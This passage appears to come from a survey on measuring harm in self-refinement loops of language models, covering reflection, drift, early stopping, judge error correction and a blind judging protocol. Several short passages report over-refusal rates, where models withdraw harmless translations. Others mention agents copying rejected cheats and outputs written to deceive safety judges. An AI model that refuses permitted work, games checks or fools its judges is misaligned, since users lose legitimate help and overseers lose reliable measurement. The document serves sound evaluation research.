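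In *Self-Reflection Makes Large Language Models Safer, Less Biased, and Ideologically Neutral*, Liu, AlDahoul and colleagues (2024) measured how often one round of reflection left harmful output in place and how often it removed harmless output. The models were told to translate French sentences into English but refuse those with offensive language. The researchers collected 445 offensive and 482 inoffensive sentences that all three tested models had initially translated, then asked each model to reconsider. GPT-4o-mini withdrew 75.8% of the offensive translations and kept 97.8% of the inoffensive ones. Gemini 1.5 Flash withdrew only 36.3% of the offensive translations but kept nearly all the inoffensive ones, while Llama-3.2-3B withdrew useful translations without becoming much safer. Translating an offensive sentence is a mild harm, and many policies would allow it.

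The researchers also tested whether the models needed to see their own translations to screen out offensive sentences. When GPT-4o-mini screened the French sentences without its translations, it caught about as many offensive ones but kept only 82.9% of the inoffensive ones. Seeing its own answer therefore made it less likely to refuse needlessly. Gemini did better without seeing its translations. GPT-4o-mini's overall accuracy ranged from 63.1% to 86.8% depending on the wording of the reflection prompt.

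GPT-4o-mini withdrew only 2.2% of the inoffensive translations, but 48% of the starting answers were unsafe, and needless refusals would make up a larger share of withdrawals if unsafe answers were rarer. If only 1% of 10,000 answers were unsafe, the model would, at the same rates, withdraw about 76 of the 100 unsafe answers and 218 of the 9,900 safe ones, or nearly three safe answers for each unsafe one. More rounds could increase the loss of safe answers. If every round withdrew another 2.2% of those remaining and never restored any, 20% would be gone after ten rounds. The true loss would probably be smaller, because the model would tend to object to the same sentences each time.

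Changing an answer without checking whether it needs changing can also cause harm directly. *RISA* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples from a method that alters a model's internal activity to adjust its refusals. A correct refusal to help rob a casino became a step-by-step guide, and a useful answer about inflating a balloon became a refusal. The paper's own method inspects the first answer and changes it only if it finds strong evidence that the refusal decision was wrong.

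Chang and colleagues report how often the model refuses harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless requests that sound risky. It would be useful to measure both rates after every round of a loop. The test sets XSTest and OR-Bench already contain suitable harmless requests, which *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) describes as having risky language but no harmful meaning.

### How much the starting point explains

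These loops started with a lot of harm to remove, whereas the code experiment of Shukla and colleagues started with programs that had no known flaws. In the two-rate model, the same loop can lower a high harm rate and raise a low one, so the results can go in opposite directions without contradicting each other.

The starting point can't be the whole explanation, though, because Shukla and colleagues tested every instruction on the same ten clean programs, and asking for features still produced about four times as many flaws as asking for security. The speed of improvement also differs between experiments. In Agyekum and Santos's cloud files, which started out flawed, the average share of failed checks fell by 38% over four rounds, while Zephyr's harm rate fell by 93% in one round.

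Much of that gap probably exists because a model can repair almost any harmful answer by replacing it with a refusal, without understanding exactly what was wrong, whereas a repaired program still has to work. In *KubeGuard*, Sgan Cohen, Malul and colleagues (2025) studied a security task with this constraint. They used language models to tighten configuration files for Kubernetes, a system that runs applications across many computers. Deleting every permission would be very secure but would break the application, so the models compared the permissions in each file with logs of what the application did and proposed removing those it didn't need.

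The researchers scored the results with F1, which combines precision (how much of what the model selects is right) and recall (how much of what it should select it finds). On files that set access rights, GPT-4o scored 0.953 and Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.808, where 1 is perfect. F1 suits a safety loop better than a count of harmful answers alone, because it penalises both missed problems and needless changes. These scores describe the finished files, so they don't show whether further rounds would help.

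Changing only the loop's goal can determine whether refinement makes text more or less toxic. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Test-Time Scaling of Discrete Diffusion Through Iterative Refinement*, worked with diffusion language models, which begin with masked text and gradually fill it in. Their loop repeatedly masks and rewrites parts of the unfinished text. It always accepts a change that raises a reward and sometimes accepts one that lowers it. The loop steers the model towards toxic text when the reward is the probability of toxic content, and towards safe text when that reward is inverted. This refinement happens while the model is generating a single answer, but a loop that rewrites finished drafts could plausibly behave the same way.

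A current model given ordinary requests would start with output much closer to the clean programs than to Zephyr's jailbroken answers. A safety loop would then have little harm to repair, so even a very low onset rate could add as much harm as the loop removes.

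## Drift, length and stopping: what else changes from round to round

Between the first draft and the last, a text can lose details, change subject or grow to many times its original length, and some chains end long before others. Any of these can change the measured harm rate, either because the loop actually produces more or less harm or because the early and late rounds contain different tasks or models.

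### Measuring how far a text has moved

One way to measure movement is with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text, and texts with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity compares two directions. It is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. If V(k) is the embedding of the text at round *k*, Javaji and colleagues define drift from origin and turn-to-turn change (which they call volatility) as

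drift(k) = 1 − V(0)·V(k) / (|V(0)| |V(k)|)

change(k) = 1 − V(k−1)·V(k) / (|V(k−1)| |V(k)|).

This example uses embeddings of two numbers, though real ones have hundreds or more. Suppose the lamp announcement has the embedding (1, 0) at round 0, (0.8, 0.6) at round 1 and (0.6, 0.8) at round 2. All three have length 1, so the denominators equal 1. Drift is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 at round 1 and 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 at round 2. The change from round 1 to round 2 is only 1 − (0.48 + 0.48) = 0.04. Drift doubled in round 2 even though the text hardly changed, because the small change went in the same direction as the earlier one.

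Neither score measures harm. A 600-word guide to cleaning products could gain one sentence recommending a mixture that gives off poisonous gas, and its embedding would probably barely move because its subject and nearly all its words would stay the same. Rewriting the guide as a poem would move the embedding much further without making the guide harmful.

Small changes of meaning build up in practice. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) reports that when models, including gpt-5.4-nano and a Claude 4.5 model, repeatedly rewrite their own text, their claims become more certain than the source. In clinical texts, versions that overstated the source's certainty tended to stay that way, while versions that understated it were more likely to flip to overstatement. If a policy forbids overstated medical claims, this loop has a low recovery rate, and the edits responsible may be a word or two long.

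Text can also lose details while keeping its general meaning. In *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026), researchers had LLMs rephrase clinical notes over five rounds and trained new predictors on the notes after each round. The predictors stayed about as good at predicting whether a patient would return to hospital, but got gradually worse at assigning diagnosis codes, which depends on finer details. A drift score could easily miss the loss of such details, for example a dose limit or an allergy warning.

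Drift scores also don't measure direction. According to *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), gpt-5-mini's revisions moved essays further than human revisions of the same essays, and mostly in a common direction, even when the model was asked for minimal edits. Chains that all move towards more confident claims can have the same average drift as chains that scatter at random, but only the former would suggest a systematic effect on harm.

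### Twelve turns without the task

Javaji and colleagues ran their twelve-turn protocol on 50 tasks each in research ideas, code and mathematics. Their turn 1 is round 0, so each chain has eleven rewrites, all made without the task statement.

Research ideas drifted the most. When the instruction asked for more novel and surprising ideas, average drift at turn 12 was 0.734 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.702 for GPT-3.5-Turbo, 0.657 for GPT-OSS-20B and 0.384 for Llama-3.1-8B. Claude's turn-to-turn change declined only slightly, staying between 0.21 and 0.24. Under "refine it", Llama's turn-to-turn change fell from 0.114 to 0.006, so its last few rounds barely changed the text.

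One of Claude's chains began with swarms of small sensors that map ocean currents. In turn 2, Claude replaced them with engineered microbes that carry sensors and copy themselves, and in turn 3 with quantum-entangled organisms that sense the future. By turn 10, it was describing the ocean as the universe's deleted browser history. A Gemini model's rating for originality rose from 6 to 9 out of 10 in three turns, while its rating for feasibility fell from 5 to 1.

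Length behaved differently from drift. Under the same instruction, Claude's ideas grew to 4.21 times their original word count and Llama's to more than 16 times. By the last turn, however, fewer than one in ten of Llama's two- and three-word phrases were new to the chain, compared with 84% of Claude's. Word count alone would therefore overstate how much Llama's risk of breaking a policy could have grown, because repeating a harmless sentence adds no new claim.

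In coding, the strongest models did best at turn 1, when Claude passed the tests on 90% of tasks under one instruction. Pass rates then fell quickly, often to almost zero by turn 4. Under vague instructions, Claude's programs grew to more than 40 times their original length in lines.

This collapse is probably weak evidence of how well the models can revise code. The tests require a short piece of code that fits a given context, including particular names and libraries, but the model no longer sees that context after turn 1. A model told to improve ten lines of unexplained code may reasonably turn them into a general-purpose tool with examples, which would fail the original tests. Accuracy on the mathematics problems rose over the twelve turns, from 32.4% to 45.2% for Claude. A written solution usually repeats enough of the problem for the model to work from in the next round, but code often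 doesn't.

The missing task doesn't seem to explain all of the fall. One of Llama's code chains passed at ten of its twelve turns and failed only at turns 5 and 6, because of an undefined name and an unclosed string. Losing the task therefore doesn't guarantee failure, and some failures are ordinary mistakes. Javaji and colleagues had no condition that repeated the task at every turn, so their data can't show how much of the fall each cause explains.

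If the first prompt contains the safety rules as well as the task, a loop that drops that prompt in later rounds also drops the rules. A rise in violations would then be evidence about that loop design, and a developer could probably avoid much of the rise by repeating the prompt each round.

### Loops that settle and loops that keep losing content

Large drift is not inevitable, even if the model sees only its latest version. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 revise 50 machine-learning abstracts ten times each. They gave the model the paper's title and asked it to make the writing clearer while preserving every claim, method, result and number. To measure change between two versions, they counted the characters that must be added, deleted or replaced to turn one into the other (the edit distance) and divided by the length of the longer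 version.

With the randomness of the model's word choice set to zero, the text changed by an average of 5.9% in the first round and 0.03% in the tenth. All 50 chains eventually returned exactly the same text, after 2.6 rounds on average. At the default setting, 47 of the 50 did so within ten rounds, and the other three made only tiny changes. Gemini 3.5 Flash compared three versions of ten abstracts and judged that all had kept their meaning, though ten is a small sample. Published abstracts are already polished, so other texts may take longer to settle.

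Once a text stops changing, it can't become harmful or recover. In the two-rate model with 1% onset and 20% recovery, chains with harmless first drafts would stay at a harm rate of 2.4% if every text froze after round 3, instead of reaching 4.3% by round 10. A flat harm curve over rounds 4 to 10 would then be poor evidence that long loops are safe, because the texts didn't change in those rounds. A study can check for this by reporting how much the text changed in each round.

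The results are less reassuring for longer documents and more varied edits. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026), GPT 5.4's score for preserving a document's content fell from 94.3% after two interactions to 71.5% after twenty. The losses slowed from 5.0 points between the second and fourth interactions to 0.6 between the last two measurements. Each additional 1,000 tokens (words or word fragments) in the document lowered the score by about 0.7 points after two interactions and 3.6 after twenty. These were delegated editing jobs, which differ from repeated polishing, and the lost content may have nothing to do with safety. But the results show that a current model can still lose a substantial part of a document over many edits.

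### Earlier errors that pull later attempts down

A loop that repeats the task every round has another problem, because the prompt also contains the last draft. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied how wrong drafts affect later attempts. They took problems in mathematics, science, code and number puzzles from eight collections, keeping only those that strong open models had sometimes solved and sometimes failed. They then compared how reasoning models did when given each problem with no wrong solutions, one, or two. The models had to check each solution they were given before writing their own.

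GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on ten competition problems fell from 51.9% with no draft to 17.5% with one wrong draft. Stronger models lost much less. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 88.8% to 88.1% on the same ten problems and from 91.1% to 84.8% on a set of 21, while Gemini 3 Pro's didn't change on either set. Those two models were already close to perfect on many of the problems, and Cheng and colleagues tested them only on mathematics, so the effect could be larger on harder tasks.

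Accuracy remained well below the no-draft level on most tasks even when the prompt labelled the draft as wrong and warned the model against copying it. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24, and each solution can be drawn as a tree of operations. Cheng and colleagues compared solutions by counting the edits needed to turn one tree into another. Solutions written after a wrong draft were closer to that draft than fresh solutions were, so the models seem to have reused parts of its reasoning.

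They also ran GPT-OSS-20B in a refinement loop, and its average accuracy over 16 chains gradually declined. Every prompt included the problem and the model's last solution, so a missing task can't explain this decline, though it could explain the one in Javaji and colleagues' code experiment. Majority voting, which draws separate answers and takes the most common one, improved steadily as the number of answers grew.

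Part of the gap between the two methods arises because voting combines answers and the loop does not. The loop's decline from its own starting accuracy is therefore clearer evidence that feeding drafts back did damage. The two-rate model gives a rough threshold for this decline. If GPT-OSS-20B starts at 51.9% accuracy, as on the ten competition problems, and repairs 17.5% of its wrong answers, its accuracy falls unless it keeps at least 84% of its right ones. The 17.5% is only a stand-in for the model's repair rate on its own answers, because the wrong drafts in that test came from other models.

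None of these experiments involved harmful output. If harmful drafts affect later drafts the way wrong solutions did, keeping them in the prompt would lower the recovery rate, as it may have done for the agents in Vaid's experiments that copied rejected cheats. Correct drafts generally raised accuracy, so keeping a harmless draft in the prompt may also help keep the next one harmless. For a current model that nearly always starts with a harmless draft, this protective effect might well be larger than the harmful one.

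Training can reduce the influence of earlier errors. Cheng and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B to start over when it judged a draft to be wrong. On the ten competition problems, this raised its accuracy after one wrong draft from 17.5% to 40.6%, but the model also made worse use of correct drafts.

### When to adjust for drift

Comparing only texts that have drifted equally far from the brief can hide a real effect of running more rounds. Suppose 5% of texts have drifted far at round 1 and 40% at round 10. At both rounds, 5% of the texts that drifted far are harmful, as are 1% of the rest. The overall harm rate then rises from 1.2% at round 1 to 2.6% at round 10, but a comparison of texts with equal drift would find no difference between the rounds.

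Here more rounds cause harm through drift, as they do through program length in the code experiments, so a developer who needs the total effect shouldn't adjust for drift. Adjusting for it tests only whether rounds also cause harm in some other way. Even that result is unreliable if something else, such as a vague brief, makes a text more likely both to drift and to become harmful.

Drift sometimes changes the subject. In the ocean chain, a safety reviewer might worry about the self-copying microbes but not about the sensors in the first draft. The loop led to the microbes, so they count toward its total effect. But a fresh request for ideas about engineered microbes might produce something equally worrying. If so, the chain would be evidence of where the instruction "more novel" leads, but not evidence that repeated revision had weakened the model's safeguards.

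Drift can also lower the harm rate by making the output useless. Nobody could build anything from the later versions of the ocean idea, and a program that doesn't run is seldom worth attacking. Suppose 2% of working programs are insecure at every round, but the share of programs that work falls from 90% to 10%. The share of all programs that both work and are insecure then falls from 1.8% to 0.2%, and the loop appears nine times safer. Reporting how many outputs still do the original task would show this.

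In other cases the harm stays the same and only the measurement changes, for instance if a judge overlooks a dangerous sentence because the text around it has grown. Separating these possibilities requires comparison groups, such as loops that restate the brief in every round. Round number can also be confounded with factors outside the text. In studies of long conversations with a persistent user, such as *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026), pressure from the user builds up over the rounds, so the studies mix its effect with that of the number of rounds.

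### Chains that stop early

If a loop stops when the output seems good enough, difficult tasks run for more rounds than easy ones, which alone can make later rounds look dangerous.

Suppose 800 of 1,000 tasks are easy and 200 are hard. In every round, a text has a 0.5% chance of being harmful if the task is easy and a 5% chance if it is hard. The easy tasks stop after round 1 and the hard ones after round 5. On average, 4 of the 800 final texts for easy tasks are harmful, compared with 10 of the 200 for hard tasks. Harm is therefore ten times as common among texts that took five rounds, even though the extra rounds had no effect on it.

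A round-by-round curve has the same flaw. It shows 1.4% at rounds 0 and 1, when all 1,000 tasks are still running, and 5% from round 2, when only the hard ones are left. Counting each finished text at its last value in every later round corrects this and gives 1.4% throughout. That is the rate among the texts users would get if the loop were capped at that round. The corrected curve still doesn't show what would have happened to the easy tasks in rounds 2 to 5, which can only be measured by running them through those rounds.

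*Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions* (Fatehi, Ghaffari and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example of how quickly the group shrinks. Its loop wrote clinical notes from 250 doctor-patient conversations and stopped rewriting each note once it passed a set of automated checks. With a small Gemma model as the writer, 183 notes needed a first rewrite, 85 a second, 62 a third and 52 a fourth. With GPT-4.1, only 61 needed a first rewrite and 9 a second. Comparing the two models at the second rewrite would therefore mean comparing about a third of Gemma's notes with GPT-4.1's nine hardest.

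With a limit of two rewrites, Gemma's accepted notes also scored higher than its rejected ones on word overlap with a reference note (0.518 against 0.456). Fatehi and colleagues avoided this selection problem in their main comparison by scoring the latest version of all 250 notes at every limit, whether or not they had passed. Overlap still fell from 0.536 with no rewrites to 0.502 with up to four, which they attribute to revision rather than selection. The loop was adding facts that the reference notes often left out, so less overlap doesn't mean a worse note.

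Stopping can also bias a harm rate downwards. GPT-4.1's provider refused to process two of the conversations, which concerned trauma and self-harm, so those chains never began. If a content filter ends chains as they approach forbidden material, the remaining chains will look safer with every round. A study should report how many chains ended at each round and why.

### Models that stop at different points

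Pooling several models adds another form of selection, because some models stop much sooner than others. Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, let six models rewrite their own system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any conversation. Each model started with an empty prompt, tested new versions in trial conversations, and could declare itself finished at any point. Runs normally ended after at most 20 versions. Each model had nine runs, three under each of three instructions: to improve itself, to make itself happier, or to do whatever it liked.

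| Model | Runs in which the model chose to stop | Average last version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 2.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 3.0 |
| Grok-4 | 67% | 12.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44% | 13.7 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 22% | 17.7 |
| GPT-4o | 11% | 18.0 |

All six Claude runs stopped at version 1 or 2 under the instruction to improve, so every prompt from version 3 onwards came from the other four models. Suppose that, at every version, prompts written by the two Claude models led to harmful output 1% of the time and prompts written by the other four did so 4% of the time. The pooled rate would rise from 3% at version 1 to 4% from version 3, even though no model's own rate had changed. Comparing each model's prompts only with its own earlier ones avoids this problem, but leaves almost no data for the Claude models.

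Grok-4's three runs under this instruction ended at version 18 or 19 because they reached the maximum input length, before the model chose to stop or reached the round limit. If long chains are also riskier, an input limit removes the riskiest ones just before the final round.

Stroganov's loop revised prompts rather than answers, and most of the analysis covers the text of those prompts, not how models behaved under them. Values such as honesty and curiosity kept appearing in the prompts, even in a GPT-4o run that he extended to 101 versions, but this is only weak evidence that behaviour stayed safe.

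One of his tests compared the models' answers before and after a prompt change. For a sample of changes made under the instruction to improve, each model answered a test question under the old prompt and again under the new one. The same model, under its old prompt, then picked the better answer without knowing which was which. A verdict counted only if it stayed the same when the order of the answers was swapped. Claude Opus 4.5's new prompts won 7 of 10 comparisons and lost 1, with most of the wins coming from its first version. GPT-5.1's new prompts won 3 of 18 and lost 8. For GPT-4o, none of 20 comparisons gave a stable verdict, even though about 30% of the distinct words in each new prompt had not been in the one before. GPT-4o's prompts drifted for dozens of rounds with no detectable effect on its answers, so neither the number of rounds nor the amount of rewording is a good guide to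 how much a loop has changed.

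## Whether the judge of harm stays the same across rounds

Refined text is often longer than the first draft or further from the brief, and either change can affect how often a judge mislabels it. If the judge makes more mistakes in later rounds, the measured harm rate can rise while the true rate stays the same.

We can describe the judge's mistakes by its sensitivity, which is the share of harmful outputs it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of harmless outputs it passes.

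### How a changing judge creates a trend

Suppose 2% of outputs are harmful at every round and the judge's sensitivity is always 90%. Of 10,000 first drafts, 200 are harmful, and the judge flags 180 of them. If its specificity is 99%, it also flags 98 of the 9,800 harmless drafts, so the observed rate is 2.8%. If specificity falls to 96% by the last round, the judge flags 180 harmful outputs and 392 harmless ones, so the observed rate doubles to 5.7% even though the true rate is still 2%.

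Length alone could cause such a fall. If a judge has a 0.1% chance of mistaking each harmless sentence for a violation, it will wrongly flag about 1% of ten-sentence texts and 3.9% of forty-sentence texts. Claude's research ideas grew about fourfold in length over the twelve turns that Javaji and colleagues ran.

When harm is rare, a fall in the judge's sensitivity lowers the observed rate only slightly. If 2% of outputs are harmful and specificity stays at 99%, a drop in sensitivity from 90% to 66% lowers the observed rate from 2.8% to 2.3%. A one-point change in specificity would move the observed rate 49 times as much as a one-point change in sensitivity, because there are 49 harmless outputs for every harmful one. The drop in sensitivity could still hide a real increase in harm. If the true rate rose from 2% to 2.7% over the same rounds, the observed rate would stay at 2.8%.

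A judge whose error rates stay constant can't create a trend in the harm rate, apart from sampling noise. It multiplies every true difference by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.89 at the starting values here, so a true rise of 2 points is measured as 1.8. A mediocre judge with constant error rates may therefore be more useful for measuring the effect of rounds than a good judge whose error rates change.

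### Correcting the observed rate

The observed rate consists of correct flags and false alarms:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the formula this way and credits it to Rogan and Gladen (1978). For the first drafts above, the formula gives (0.0278 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.0178/0.89, or 2.0%. For the last round, it gives (0.0572 + 0.96 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.96 − 1) = 0.0172/0.86, also 2.0%.

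The trend disappears only because the correction uses each round's own specificity. If it used the first round's specificity of 99% for both rounds, the corrected rate for the last round would be 5.3%, and most of the false trend would remain.

Correcting for the classifier's errors matters most when harm is rare. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) used a classifier to look for security weaknesses in add-on packages for AI agents. On 200 packages with known answers, the classifier had a sensitivity of 82.5% and a specificity of 94.2%. The correction raised the estimated rate of vulnerable packages only from 26.1% to 26.5%, because missed weaknesses and false alarms nearly cancelled out. If only 2% of packages had been vulnerable, the same classifier would have flagged 7.3%.

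*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes how a judge with constant error rates overstates harm when the true rate is below a certain point and understates it when the true rate is above that point. For a judge with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, the point is 9%, so it would overstate harm in a loop that starts with clean drafts and understate it in one that starts with jailbroken answers.

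The formula can't correct for a judge that misses nearly everything. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined judges of agents that handle transactions and found that the judge's sensitivity was about 20%. On one dataset the judge flagged nothing, which gave no usable bound on the true rate without human labels. The paper also calculates that an observed rate of 10% could correspond to a true rate of 29 to 56%, but offers this only as an illustration because it measured sensitivity for kinds of defect, not for individual turns. If a judge flagged nothing over ten refinement rounds, that would likewise be poor evidence of safety unless someone had checked that the judge could detect the harm in question.

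The corrected rate can even be negative. If the judge flags 0.5% of outputs and its specificity is estimated at 99%, the formula gives −0.6%. This may be sampling noise, or the specificity may have been measured on texts that were harder to judge. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when sensitivity + specificity − 1 is small, because dividing by a small number magnifies every error.

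### What can change a safety judge's error rates

There is good evidence that the accuracy of safety judges depends on features of the output that refinement could change. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, tested commonly used safety judges and found that changing the style of the outputs could raise the share of harmful ones they missed by up to 24 percentage points on the same dataset. The fall in sensitivity from 90% to 66% in the example above is a change of that size. When outputs were written to deceive the judge, some judges missed every harmful one. Ordinary refinement routinely changes style, though it isn't designed to deceive a judge.

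*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judges with human labels on answers to jailbreak attacks. It measured AUROC, the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen harmful answer above a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect judge scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. One judge, JailJudge, scored between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack. Some attacks produce distorted text, so these figures probably overstate how poorly judges would do on well-written revisions. But the paper also reports that judges validated on one model's outputs do worse on another's. A team therefore can't assume that a judge's published error rates hold for its own refinement loop, even at round 0.

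A judge's reliability also depends on the subject of the text. According to *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), model judges are better at spotting explicit harm such as violence than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. The amount of disagreement between judges also varies with the safety criterion. If successive rounds turn a general budgeting tip into specific investment advice, the judge may become less reliable as the text becomes riskier.

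Putting the policy in the judge's prompt may not prevent this. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) reports that safety judges mostly apply their own definition of "unsafe", even when the prompt gives them a different one. Such a judge could easily pass the lamp announcement's false "all day" because it doesn't look dangerous, even if the advertising policy in the prompt forbids misleading claims.

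These studies compare styles, attacks, models and subjects, but not rounds. The size of the shift in a typical refinement loop seems to be unknown. It could be small if the loop barely changes its text after round 2.

### Human labels at early and late rounds

Researchers can test whether the judge stays the same across rounds by having people label one sample of outputs from early rounds and another from late rounds, then calculating the judge's sensitivity and specificity on each. Pooling the two samples would hide any change in the judge. *Bias and Uncertainty* notes that one set of error rates can in principle serve several models if the judge behaves the same way on all of them. Reusing one set across rounds likewise assumes that the judge behaves the same way in every round.

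The labelled outputs should also come from the experiment itself. *Measuring the Prevalence* warns that error rates from a convenient test set will mislead if the judge makes more mistakes on riskier content, and recommends drawing the labelled sample by the same random design as the main sample. At a harm rate of 2%, 500 randomly chosen outputs contain only about ten harmful ones, which is very few for estimating sensitivity. One solution is to label every flagged output and a random sample of the rest, and weight each label by the number of outputs it represents.

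The judge's error rates are estimates, so the final interval should include their uncertainty. This table continues the example, with a true rate of 2% and specificity falling from 99% to 96%. It assumes that the judge rates 5,000 outputs at each round and that people label a separate sample, including 50 harmful outputs per round. The margins are approximate 95% intervals in percentage points.

| Harmless outputs labelled at each round | First-round rate | Last-round rate | Change between them |
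|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | ±1.6 | ±3.2 | ±3.6 |
| 2,000 | ±0.7 | ±1.2 | ±1.4 |
| Error rates known exactly | ±0.5 | ±0.7 | ±0.9 |

With 200 harmless labels per round, the corrected change in the example would be about zero, give or take 3.6 points, so the study couldn't rule out a real rise as large as the false one of 2.9 points. Judging more outputs would barely reduce this uncertainty, because nearly all of it comes from the estimate of specificity. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives an interval that accounts for it and a way to divide the labelling that shortens the interval. When harm is this rare, most of the labelling should go into measuring false alarms.

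The usual formulas for such intervals also assume that outputs are independent, but drafts from the same task are not. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) handles a similar problem with a bootstrap. GPT-5.4 had classified pairs of comments from reviews of 82 scientific papers. In each of 10,000 repetitions, the researchers drew 82 papers with replacement, kept all the pairs from each paper together, drew new values for sensitivity and specificity from their estimated distributions, and applied the correction. The middle 95% of the results formed the interval. In a refinement experiment, researchers would resample tasks instead of papers and keep all rounds and repeated chains from each task together.

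This bootstrap understates uncertainty when the judge makes no mistakes on the labelled sample. Every repetition then uses a specificity of exactly 100%, even though a judge with a false-alarm rate of up to about 1.5% could plausibly produce no false alarms on 200 harmless outputs.

*Bias and Uncertainty* also covers PPI++, a method that doesn't need the judge's sensitivity or specificity. It takes the harm rate in the human labels and adds the judge's flag rate on all outputs minus its flag rate on the labelled ones. Suppose people find 2% of 500 late outputs harmful, while the judge flags 6.2% of those 500 and 5.7% of all late outputs. The labelled sample apparently contained slightly more suspicious text than average, so the full adjustment lowers the estimate to 1.5%. In practice, the adjustment is scaled to reduce the variance of the estimate. PPI++ still needs a separate set of human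 labels for each round it corrects.

### Broken text that a judge calls harmful

A judge may also flag text that is too garbled to harm anyone. *SafeStart* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026) studied models that split their work among many small subnetworks, called experts, and use only a few for each word or word fragment. Using even fewer makes a model faster, and the researchers tested whether it also makes the model less safe. They sent each model 472 harmful requests and had Llama Guard 3, a model trained to detect unsafe content, judge the answers.

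Qwen3-30B normally uses eight experts at a time. Cutting this to two raised the share of answers to plain requests that Llama Guard 3 flagged from 1.27% to 31.57%. But 67 of the 147 newly flagged answers were degenerate, meaning that more than half of their three-word sequences were repeats. The model had largely stopped working, and its score on school arithmetic fell from 92.7% to 3.1%. The share flagged by a second judge, the HarmBench classifier, rose by only 1.48 points.

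These answers have no human labels, so the data don't show which judge was closer to the true increase. Without the degenerate answers, the rise under Llama Guard 3 is still about 16 points, far more than under the HarmBench classifier. The 16-point figure could be too high if the repetition test missed other kinds of nonsense. The HarmBench classifier may have missed real violations, because it requires a substantial instance of the requested harm and wasn't trained on the format of many of the requests.

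Refinement rarely damages a model's output this badly, but it can make text repetitive, as it did with Llama's later research ideas under Javaji and colleagues' protocol. If a study uses only the labels "harmful" and "harmless", researchers could mistake this drop in quality for a loss of safety.

*SafeStart* also shows how much labels change when the model does not. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues reran the unmodified Qwen1.5-MoE on the same plain requests in a different order. They had turned off random word choice, but small numerical differences in how the hardware processes a batch can still change the text. Nine of the 472 labels changed, four from safe to harmful and five from harmful to safe. When the model used three experts instead of four, 28 labels changed, 14 in each direction. The net change was zero, but significantly more labels changed than in the rerun.

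Those nine changes would look like onset and recovery in a refinement experiment. Llama Guard 3 had flagged 36 of the original answers and passed 436, so the rerun produced an apparent onset rate of 0.9% and an apparent recovery rate of 14% without any revision. These are close to the 1% and 20% in the two-rate example. A study that reports onset and recovery should therefore also report both rates for a rerun of the unchanged procedure, since only changes beyond those rates are evidence of an effect.

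### The same text, judged again

A single run can show an effect in the wrong direction. In *Transcribe, Then Reason* (Li and Shi, 2026), models wrote reviews of long recordings and documents, and GPT-5.4 counted the claims that the source didn't support. One experiment added a refinement step in which the model rewrote its review and had to back each claim with an exact quotation. On two long documents reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7, a single run suggested that refinement had increased the number of unsupported claims. Over five runs, the average count fell from 62.8 to 49.8 on one document and from 40.6 to 32.2 on the other.

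The averages don't establish a general improvement either. On a third document, reviewed by Gemini 3.1 Pro, the count rose from 15.6 to 21.8. Given the reported spread between runs, none of these three changes is statistically significant at the 5% level in a simple test. The clearest result among the seven combinations of document and model was a fall from 7.8 to 3.6. Also, unsupported claims are a measure of accuracy, and most of them wouldn't break any content policy.

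Much of the noise came from the judge. Li and Shi had GPT-5.4 judge one unchanged review four times, and it counted 47, 85, 85 and 97 unsupported claims. In three passes over another review, it counted 25, 45 and 59. On a review with about 20 unsupported claims, repeated counts differed by only about one. Li and Shi attribute the large swings to long lists of claims that hit the judge's output limit. If later rounds produce longer texts with more claims to list, the judge could become less consistent with every round. A yes-or-no verdict on harm should be steadier than a long count, though borderline cases can still get different verdicts on repeated passes.

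Li and Shi also used Claude Opus 4.7 as a second judge. It counted about 29% fewer unsupported claims than GPT-5.4, but the two judges' counts moved in the same direction in seven of ten detailed comparisons. Two of the three disagreements involved very low counts. Judges from different model families may therefore show the same trend but give different counts, so it is risky to use one judge for early rounds and another for late ones.

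### A blind judging protocol

A judge that knows which text is the final version may expect it to be better, and one that shares the loop's history can become too generous, as GPT-3.5 did with the essays of Pan, He and colleagues. The following procedure guards against both problems and against the errors described above:

1. Collect the outputs of all rounds and comparison groups before judging any of them, and use one fixed version of the judge throughout.
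2. Remove round numbers, critics' comments and phrases such as "here is the improved version". Give each output a random identifier and shuffle the whole set.
3. Show the judge the original request, the policy and one output, without earlier drafts.
4. Never show a human rater two outputs from the same chain. Run a model judge afresh for each output, so that nothing carries over.
5. Use a judge from a different model family than the generator and critic, and a second judge from yet another family on at least part of the set.
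6. Judge the same text several times, say three, and report how often the verdict changes at each round. Human raters can get a few duplicates in different sessions.
7. Give broken or off-task output its own label, separate from harmful, harmless and refused.
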